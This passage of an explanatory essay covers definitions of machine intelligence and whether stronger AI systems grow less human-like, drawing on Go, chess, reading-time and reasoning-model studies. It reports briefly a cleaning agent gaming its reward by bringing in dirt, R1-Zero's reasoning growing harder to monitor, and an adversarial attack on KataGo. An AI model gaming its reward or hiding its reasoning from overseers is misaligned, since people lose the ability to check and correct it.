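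| Program | Minutes thinking | Expected minutes driving | Total | Total on a phone ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the motorway at once | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Checks the traffic, then chooses | 2 | 23 | 25 | 23.2 |
| Simulates traffic across the city | 15 | 18 | 33 | 19.5 |

The simulation finds the best route, but it takes too long on the slow phone and wins only on the fast one. The best program for the task therefore depends on the machine that runs it, so computing power is part of the definition of a good decision-maker, not just something that helps one.

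The same reasoning may explain some of the differences between how humans and machines play chess. A chess master who examines 44 positions could be running something close to the best program for a slow brain with an excellent memory for patterns, while full-width search suited Deep Blue's chips. In *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview with Martin Ford, Russell similarly says that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions and to control its own deliberation, so it reached good moves with less computation.

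Bounded optimality is hard to achieve because designers have to find the best program among a vast number of candidates. Russell and Subramanian could prove their results only for fairly simple kinds of agent. They therefore proposed a looser standard for complicated tasks. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine.

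### Can one number cover every environment?

A rational vacuum cleaner may be useless at anything except cleaning. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that rewards generality. Their informal definition, which *A Simple Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes and combines with McCarthy's, is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they made it exact:

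intelligence of an agent = sum over environments of 2^(–K) × (the agent's score in that environment)

The formula uses environments, rewards and program lengths, and doesn't refer to people. An environment is anything that a computer could simulate and that sends the agent observations and rewards. The agent's score is its expected total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra digit halves the environment's weight. Simple environments therefore count most, in keeping with the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief.

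A case with only two environments shows how it works.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Agent A gets (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.03125 × 0.2) = 0.231, and agent B gets (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.03125 × 1.0) = 0.156. A is more intelligent by this measure because it does better in the simpler environment, which has more weight, even though B has the higher average score.

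But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in command for the second environment, a very short program can describe it. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to measure the programs. If another reference machine swaps the two values of K, A's total falls to 0.078 and B's rises to 0.266. B now counts as the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

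Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how far this problem goes in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because a fixed translation program can convert one machine's descriptions into another's, which changes every K by at most the translator's length. But in Legg and Hutter's sum, a difference of c digits can change a weight by a factor of 2ᶜ. The swap above reversed the ranking by changing K by only 3, which changed the weights by a factor of 8.

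Leike and Hutter give the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. AIXI uses the same weights to estimate which environment it is probably in. They constructed a reference machine that gives great weight to environments in which any departure from an arbitrary routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings some reward, AIXI follows it and never finds out whether departing from it would have that result. This agent can score close to the minimum when measured on another reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

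Researchers could avoid such a contrived machine by agreeing to use a small, ordinary one. The scores would then be comparable, but only by a convention, like the length of a metre, and the agreement would not show that the chosen weights are correct. Even then, researchers could not calculate the exact score, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for everything. McCarthy also mentions this limit, but he thought short descriptions could be illuminating even when nobody can prove they are the shortest.

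### Chollet's alternative: efficiency in learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. The skill then reflects their effort more than the system's intelligence. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his formula averages the following quantity over many tasks:

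difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. Their decisions are equally good, but Chollet would call the first program more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge.

Chollet defined the quantities in this formula using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. He offered a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea that objects persist.

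Chollet argued that no system can be general over every conceivable task, so a useful test has to specify a range of tasks, and he chose the range that people can handle. His definition therefore still depends on people, who determine which puzzles are worth solving and how much knowledge counts as basic, even though a system does not have to solve the puzzles the way people do.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player must find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher by using fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game.

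A model's score on such games can also depend on its harness, the software that passes it each observation, manages its memory and carries out its moves. For example, the same model might score 50 per cent with a plain harness that works with any company's models, and 90 per cent with one that the model's developer designed to manage its memory of the game so far.

If only decision quality matters, both results are valid scores for different agents, since each agent consists of the model and its harness. On Chollet's definition, it matters what the developer's harness contributes. General help with remembering a long game is no more suspicious than giving a person a notebook, but help designed for this kind of game would be built-in knowledge, which should count against the system. We can't tell from the scores alone which kind of help the harness gives, or how much the model practiced on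 similar games in training.

### Defining general intelligence by human abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition that refers to people even more directly. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived by studying how people's scores on many mental tests vary together. The list has ten categories, each worth 10 per cent:

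- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
- reasoning about new problems, working memory, and speed
- storing long-term memories and retrieving them accurately
- processing images and processing sound

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a total of 27 per cent and GPT-5, then a new model, 57 per cent. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage because they did not keep learning from their conversations. The profile of scores is more informative than a single measure of decision quality because it shows developers which abilities are missing. A single total hides this, as the researchers acknowledge. A system with full marks in nine categories and none in long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent but could not learn a new job over several weeks.

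McCarthy had already pointed out a problem with this approach. A child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to do well on other mental tests, perhaps because the task shows how much information the child can handle at once. The same task is trivial for a computer, and success at it predicts nothing about the computer's other abilities. The ten categories describe how abilities go together in people, and a machine's abilities may go together differently. The test can still be useful, for example to an employer who wants to know whether a machine can do everything an educated adult can. But it measures how much of the range of human abilities a machine covers, and weighting the ten categories equally is as much a convention as Legg and Hutter's choice of reference machine.

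### What the definition leaves out

Every version of the decision-quality standard needs an objective that the standard itself does not supply. Russell made this point in another contribution to Edge, where he wrote that being better at making decisions "is not the same as making better decisions". A machine can maximise its utility function brilliantly and still do something that any ordinary person would call stupid, because the function is wrong. He complained that AI researchers had treated the utility function as somebody else's responsibility, an excuse nobody would accept from a person. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) gives the example of a cleaning agent that earns points for the dirt it collects, and so brings in a load of dirt each morning to clean up.

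Defining intelligence as decision quality also leaves out understanding, since an agent that looks up its moves in a table scores the same as one that works them out. Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments makes a lookup table less practical, and Chollet's demand for quick learning makes it harder still to succeed without grasping the problem, but both test understanding only indirectly. Brock proposes viewing intelligence as a particular kind of computation, though not as a definition. He prefers to study the mechanism behind behaviour, partly because behaviour can vary without limit as conditions change, while the agent's physical make-up limits the mechanism. He has not yet established which principles distinguish intelligent computation from other computation, so his proposal is still a research programme.

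The definition also leaves open whether a machine experiences anything. This is an advantage for Russell's purpose, since a machine's effect on the world depends on what it does. But measuring decision quality can't tell us whether a machine can suffer, because a machine could score highly either way.

Finally, the formulas assume a clear boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Jaron Lanier questioned such boundaries in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the piece that prompted Russell's 2014 comment. He pointed out that automatic translation depended on examples from millions of human translators, and that companies had to collect new examples every day because slang and current events changed. If we tested only the program, we would credit it with the quality of the translations and overlook the people whose work made them possible.

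Other people also affect what counts as a good decision. Brooks imagines a robot that cares for an elderly man at home. One morning it finds that he has had an accident in bed, and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. A designer could put numbers on his privacy, his health and his family's trust, and apply the expected-utility rule. Choosing the numbers would be the hard part, because they depend on this man and his family and will change as he grows frailer. Brooks offers no simple score for the job and thinks people could judge such a robot only by giving it new challenges over many years, much as no multiple-choice test can show that someone deserves a PhD.

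## Do systems become less like people as they become stronger?

A machine judged only on the quality of its decisions may improve by becoming more like people or less like them. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure separately how strong the same system is and how closely it resembles people.

Board games make both strength and human-likeness easy to measure. Researchers can measure a program's strength by its results against other players. To measure human-likeness, they give the program positions from games between people and count how often it picks the move the person played. No program could reach 100 per cent, because two people in the same position often choose different moves.

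### AlphaGo Zero and professional players

DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against themselves. One of them beat Lee Sedol, a leading Go professional, in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started from random moves and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop:

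1. A neural network takes in the board, gives every move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search looks ahead 1,600 times, mostly along the moves the network rates highly. It usually arrives at better moves than the network alone would choose.
3. The program plays whole games against itself, using the moves from the search.
4. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. The better network then makes the next search better.

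After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in amateur games between people. They then tested all the networks on games between professionals.

| Network | Professionals' moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games for 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
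| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play program became the stronger player within 24 hours, although it predicted fewer of the professionals' moves. It was better at judging who would win their games. (Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at this too, but their own table shows the reverse.)

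More self-play did not take AlphaGo Zero steadily further from human play. The larger version, which trained for longer, matched professionals' moves more often than the smaller one did. It also won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. We can't tell how much of the closer match with professionals came from the longer training and how much from the larger network.

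The percentages also describe the network without its search, so they don't measure how often the complete player would have chosen a professional's move. On a rating scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four, the larger network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search.

AlphaGo Zero acquired much of the same knowledge as human Go players, but in a different order. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. After three hours of training it focused greedily on captures, much as a human beginner does. But it mastered ladders, which are capture sequences that can run across the whole board, only much later, although they are among the first things people learn.

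### Chess programs and ordinary players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran a larger test in chess. They took games from the website Lichess and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each group. They left out the openings, which many players know by heart, and moves made when players were short of time.

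The researchers compared three kinds of chess program. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, searched with alpha-beta pruning, as Deep Blue did. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. They built the third, Maia, by training a network like Leela's on human games, 12 million for each rating group, and had it pick moves without search.

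| Program | Version | Highest match with human moves in any rating group |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | Weakest in the comparison | 26.3% |
| Leela | Intermediate | 37.1% |
| Leela | Strongest | 46.0% |
| Stockfish | Search depth 1 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish | Search depth 5 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish | Search depth 15 | 41.1% |
| Maia | Trained on players rated about 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia | Trained on players rated about 1900 | 52.9% |

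The chess program Leela matched human moves more often as it became stronger, while Stockfish's rate of matching them barely depended on its strength. Websites often make a chess program beatable by limiting how far it searches, but the weakened program makes different mistakes from a weak player. Limiting Stockfish's search did not make it play more like a person, and its strongest versions best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players.

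People and strong programs often choose the same move, partly because many positions have only one good move, such as recapturing a piece. But Maia was also the best at predicting people's blunders. Strong programs differed from one another too. The strongest Leela chose the same move as the 1900-level Maia in 63 per cent of positions, but agreed with the strongest Stockfish in only 47 per cent.

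Later results cast doubt on Leela's upward trend. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of Leela with widely different ratings, which matched 44.5, 43.6 and 44.0 per cent of human moves, from weakest to strongest. Perhaps likeness to human play rises while a program is learning to play sensibly and then levels off. In the same test, the strongest Leela matched 40 per cent of the moves of the weakest group of players and 48 per cent of those of the best, so stronger players played more like the program.

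Programs that imitate human chess players have kept getting better at it. Tang and colleagues' Maia-2, which covers all skill levels with a single network, matched 53 per cent of human moves on their test. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1 per cent on another set of positions, where Maia-2 matched 52.0. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 was not designed for chess, but it also beat Maia-2 on those positions, with 53.7 per cent. Unlike Maia-2, it had the advantage of seeing the game's earlier moves.

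These figures measure likeness to players of a given level, not to any one person. *Matilda* (2026) notes that further training on one player's games raised Maia's match with that player by four or five percentage points, but took at least 5,000 games.

Maia-3 may resemble people in more than the moves it chooses. Users can set the skill level it imitates, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a higher setting draws on deeper layers. The paper compares this with the finding that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The parallel is suggestive, but using deeper layers is not the same as looking more moves ahead.

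### Search that stays close to people

Search is a likely reason that programs become less like people. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small tree search to Maia, the share of human moves it matched fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. But *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a way to search without this loss. The method starts with a network trained to imitate people and penalises the search for moving away from that network's probabilities.

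Suppose that in some position people play move A 60 per cent of the time, move B 30 per cent, and move C almost never. The search finds that B is clearly better than A and C is very slightly better than B. Plain imitation picks A, and unrestricted search picks C. The penalised search picks B, because C's small advantage doesn't outweigh the penalty on such an unusual move.

In chess and Go, this method predicted human moves better than imitation alone and won more than 85 per cent of its games against the imitating network. People also look ahead, so a moderate amount of search can correct the network's errors as a person would. This is the clearest case of one system becoming both stronger and more human-like, although it was compared with an imitator, not with the strongest engines.

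### Reading times

Language models allow a different comparison, because people's reading times reveal something about which words they expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = –log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/256 has a surprisal of 8. People tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal. If a model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, its surprisal should help predict how long the reader spends on each word.

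Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people reading ten stories, and the other came from tracking the eyes of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted the reading times from simple properties, such as word length, then measured how much adding a model's surprisal improved the prediction.

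In every model family, the smallest model was the most useful for predicting how fast people read, and each larger one was less useful, although the larger models predicted the text itself better. Their predictions of reading speed were especially poor for nouns, adjectives and names. For example, a large model that has processed thousands of articles about a minor politician may give his surname a probability of one half after his first name, but a reader who has never heard of him slows down at the surname.

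Earlier studies had found that better language models fit reading times better. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. Most models of a modern size fitted best after about two billion tokens of training and then moved away from human expectations. Chinchilla was trained on 700 times as many tokens. Early training makes a model more like a reader, and further training gives it knowledge that no reader has.

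Memorisation of the test passages by larger models is unlikely to be the main cause of the effect. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), the effect persisted in models trained on text that overlapped very little with the passages. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding from reading times to brain scans. It compares the scans with a model's word probabilities rather than with the activity inside the network.

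In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) think the reason is how eyes move. A reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than a quarter of a second, which is too short for the brain to combine everything that came before it. The eyes may instead respond to simple patterns, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous word. IBM's speech group used counts like these in its trigram model. Michaelov and Levy followed ten models through training and found that the models' surprisal matched reading times most closely at about the point when it was most similar to these counts. If they are right, the poorer fit shows only that larger models are less like the fast, shallow part of reading, not that they understand text less like people do.

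There are also exceptions. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) reports that the medium-sized GPT-2 model consistently predicted reading times better than the small one on OneStop, a recent dataset with many participants. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them on three eye-tracking datasets. For three of these models, the table shows how much surprisal late in training improved predictions of total reading time. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the datasets differ in size.

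| What people read | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model fitted best for the novel and by far the worst for the encyclopedia-style passages. News and encyclopedias may contain more facts that a large model has learned and readers have not, but the datasets also had different readers, so the type of text may not be the cause. Michaelov and Levy's explanation worked for the news reports and the encyclopedia-style passages but not for the novel. These models are tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from the results how well today's largest models would fit.

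### Reasoning without human examples

Moves and reading times reveal little about intermediate steps, but a language model's chain of thought shows some of them in writing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to solve competition problems without worked human solutions. As its success rate rose, its reasoning became hard to read and mixed several languages in a single answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) links the mixing to the underlying model, which had learned from text in many languages, especially English and Chinese. The reward depended on the final answer, so training did not encourage readable reasoning.

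DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style before applying reinforcement learning. Some of these examples were R1-Zero's own answers, which people had filtered and corrected, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). The developers also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language and trained it further on writing and other general tasks.

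R1's reasoning was readable, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives its score on the same mathematics competition as 79.8 per cent, against R1-Zero's 71. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's developers had hoped that human-designed examples would improve performance as well as readability. The scores are consistent with this, but R1 went through several extra stages of training, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. The reward for keeping to one language, which also made R1's reasoning more like a person's, reduced its performance somewhat.

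Reasoning can be hard to read and still resemble human thought. Bilingual people switch languages in conversation, and a mathematician's rough notes may mean nothing to a colleague. R1-Zero shows that training on outcomes alone can make a model's written steps harder for people to follow, and so make the model harder to monitor by reading them. This does not show that the model found a method of solving problems that no person could use.

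### Unfamiliar mistakes and shared ideas

Strong systems can also differ from people in the errors they make. The Go program KataGo normally plays far better than any person, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat it. The attacking program won by steering the game so that KataGo's stones formed a ring, which it then captured. The attack could succeed even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

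KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made the attacks harder but did not stop them. A new attacker won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added more positions, another attacker won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply. People can easily handle these positions correctly.

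KataGo's weakness shows that a program can outplay every human on average and still fail where an ordinary player would not. Games between strong players rarely produce these rings, so a program can win almost all such games without learning to deal with a ring. But the attacks do not show that becoming stronger caused the weakness, since a weaker program might make the same mistake.

A program that learns without human games can also end up with ideas that people recognise. Tang and colleagues cite research that found familiar human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people did not already have, and gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at solving such positions. Four players are too few to show how well the teaching would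 work in general, and solving selected positions is easier than using an idea in a game. Still, at least some of the ideas AlphaZero had discovered were new to people, and people could learn them.

### What the training rewards

Monroe and colleagues used the same new network design for two purposes. They trained one network on human games to make Maia-3, and another on games that Leela had played against itself, which made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in tournaments. They conclude that strength and compatibility with people need not conflict. This holds for the design, but achieving both took two separate networks with different training.

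How closely a system resembles people therefore depends more on how it is trained than on how strong it is. When a program learns only from winning or from correct answers, its choices can become more human as it learns the basics, because people and machines both find the obvious good moves. After that, it may become less like people, since nothing in the training rewards human habits. AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less accurately than a weaker program that had studied human games, and R1-Zero's written steps became harder to follow. Developers can keep a system more like people by training it on human examples or penalising it for departing from them, sometimes with no loss of strength.

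However, a model that learns from human text does not necessarily come to expect the same words a human reader would. Language models get better at predicting what people write by learning from far more text than anyone could read, and in most of the English tests this eventually made them worse at predicting how people read.

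## Are language models simulations of people?

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, and its output often reads as if a person wrote it because it is trained to predict the next word. Newell and Simon designed the General Problem Solver (GPS) to follow the steps of human thought, but nobody designed language models to do that.

The table gives invented probabilities, at two stages of training, for the next word in the sentence "Anna hid the chocolate in the drawer, Ben moved it to the cupboard while she was out, and when she came back she looked for it in the …".

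| Next word | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| drawer | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| cupboard | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| fridge | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| anything else | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The early model gives "cupboard" a higher probability than "drawer", because the cupboard is where the chocolate is and the last hiding place mentioned. The author wrote "drawer", because Anna doesn't know that Ben moved the chocolate. The early model gave "drawer" a probability of 0.30, so its loss on this word is –ln(0.30), or 1.20. Training shifts the weights to reduce the loss, which falls to 0.22 at a probability of 0.80. Over millions of stories, the model predicts better if its predictions depend on what each character knows, so training can teach it to track this without a programmer writing a rule about beliefs. For example, if Anna had watched Ben through the window, "cupboard" should become more likely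 than "drawer".

To produce text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again.

### Writing like a person and thinking like one

Text is the product of someone's thinking, but it usually leaves out most of the steps. A model could arrive at "drawer" by keeping track of what Anna believes, or by using a pattern learned from similar stories, where characters usually look in the first hiding place.

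Small changes to a story can help distinguish these explanations. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that a character who read the label would expect chocolate, but it predicted the same when the bag was transparent and she could see the popcorn. Later models may not make this mistake, but it shows that a model can give the same answer as a person without following the same reasoning.

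Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest another test based on the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot with no hidden notes has nowhere to record a choice, so it produces each answer to fit the previous ones. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits, but if the user regenerates that reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. The conversation looks like an ordinary game even though the chatbot never chose an object. Shanahan and colleagues add that this is easy to fix by letting the chatbot write the object down where the user can't see it. Modern models that reason before answering could do this.

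### Simulators and role play

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is a new kind of system. Earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains that, in this view, GPT is none of these but can write characters that act like any of them, just as the laws of physics can produce a person or a rock without being either.

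The essay therefore separates the simulator, which is the trained model, from the characters it produces, which janus calls simulacra. A better simulator does not necessarily produce cleverer characters. For example, if the text so far is a bad student's exam paper, the best prediction is a wrong answer. A poor answer may thus reflect the character implied by the prompt rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

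Shanahan and colleagues develop a similar view of chatbots. Before the user types anything, the developer gives the model a description of a helpful assistant, often with some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh the description. Users have coaxed chatbots this way into playing spurned lovers or rogue machines, both familiar characters in fiction. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer because it keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation continues.

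They also use the idea to explain false statements. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken, but the model is playing the part of a knowledgeable assistant, using text from when the statement was true.

Janus and Shanahan use "simulation" to mean producing text that matches what a character might say, which is different from the kind of simulation Newell and Simon attempted. Shanahan and colleagues stress that the underlying system is very unlike a person, since it learns language from a body of text rather than by living in the world among other speakers. Janus and Shanahan are also describing models fresh from pretraining. Developers now train chatbots much further, partly to make them keep to one character, so the picture of a performer with no fixed part fits current products less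 well.

### Sutton's objection and Karpathy's ghosts

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he adopted McCarthy's definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals. He argued that predicting the next word is not a goal in this sense, because the prediction doesn't affect which word comes next. He also said that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. While in use, it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and its weights don't change if something unexpected happens. He contrasted this with an infant, who tries things and finds out what happens.

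Patel replied that a language model could hardly predict trillions of words without some model of the world they describe. He accepted that future systems will learn mostly from experience, but thought imitation gives them a good start. A model that has learned from people gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. He pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel also argued that people imitate their elders too, because nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely.

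Sutton agreed about the seal hunters but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. He thought mathematics was a special case because a machine can work out the consequences of its assumptions without observing anything. He also conceded that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but he objected on the historical grounds he had given in *The Bitter Lesson*.

Sutton distinguishes too sharply between predicting what people say and predicting what happens. Human text includes weather records, laboratory results and chess games, and a model that predicts the next entry in a weather record is predicting the weather. He is right that the model cannot check such predictions during pretraining. His view of language models may have softened, or the interview may have made it sound harsher than it was. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*,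 he now says they account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, took a position between the two in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He accepted that language models fall short of the bitter lesson, since people are involved in every stage of their training. But he doubted that animals learn from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour because evolution has prepared its brain. It couldn't do so if it had to discover running by twitching its muscles at random. Karpathy argued that developers can't rerun evolution but can pretrain models on the internet, and he called pretraining "our crappy evolution".

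He described the result as a ghost, an imperfect replica distilled from human documents, rather than an animal. Further training might make ghosts more like animals, or the two might stay as different as planes and birds. The comparison with flight is an old one, but language models differ from planes in that they are made largely from records of the beings they are compared with.

Patel objected in a later interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, that evolution supplies a way of learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining supplies both. The model stores facts and also develops general procedures, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. He suspected that the facts hinder the model, because models do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures.

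Sutton had set out his alternative earlier that year in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. They thought progress from human data alone was slowing (TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025) and predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. They wanted rewards to come from consequences, such as whether someone enjoyed a cake, rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. An expert who fails to see the merit of an unusual recipe will mark it down, and the agent will never learn that it works.

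One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error. This supports their claim that experience can supply far more data than people can. The example also supports Patel, since AlphaProof began with human work. AlphaGo Zero learned without starting from human work, but Karpathy points out that Go is a small, closed world with fixed rules.

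### Can an imitator exceed the people it imitates?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model trained to copy people can outperform them. They trained language models with 50 million parameters on the written moves of online games, using only games between players rated below a certain limit. The models were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

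The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player with a lead of nearly 500 points can expect to win more than nine games in ten. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

The models exceeded their limits only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how the program picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model gives it. A lower temperature favours the more likely moves. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Near zero, the program almost always plays the most likely move.

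Zhang and colleagues explain this as a kind of majority vote. Suppose three equally strong players face the same four positions, and each has a different blind spot.

| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good move | good move | blunder | good move |
| 2 | good move | blunder | good move | good move |
| 3 | blunder | good move | good move | good move |
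| 4 | blunder | blunder | blunder | blunder |

Each of the three players makes two good moves out of four. A model that copied their moves in proportion to how often they played them would also average two, because it would copy their blunders. A model that always plays the most popular move makes three, more than any of the players it learned from.

In position 4, all three fall for the same trap, so the majority chooses the wrong move too. Voting removes errors only if they differ from person to person, and it increases errors if most voters are usually wrong. Suppose three voters each choose independently between two moves. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right just 35 per cent. Voting also can't produce a move that none of the voters would consider.

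The experiment's details fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by much more in a few positions, presumably those where players often blunder in different ways. Players rated up to 1500 also varied less in their choice of moves than weaker players, which may be why the third model gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. They could measure variety only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames, and did not vary it while keeping the players' strength the same. They also warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

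Imitators can exceed people in other ways. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat every expert it copies if each is good at a different part of the task and guesses elsewhere. A language model likewise combines more specialist knowledge than any one author has. Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. In *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) pointed out that someone can easily scramble a password with a one-way code and write down the scrambled version followed by the original, but a reader would have to break the code to predict the original. The training task can therefore reward abilities beyond those people need to write the text, though a model may never learn them.

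### Centaur and the return of cognitive simulation

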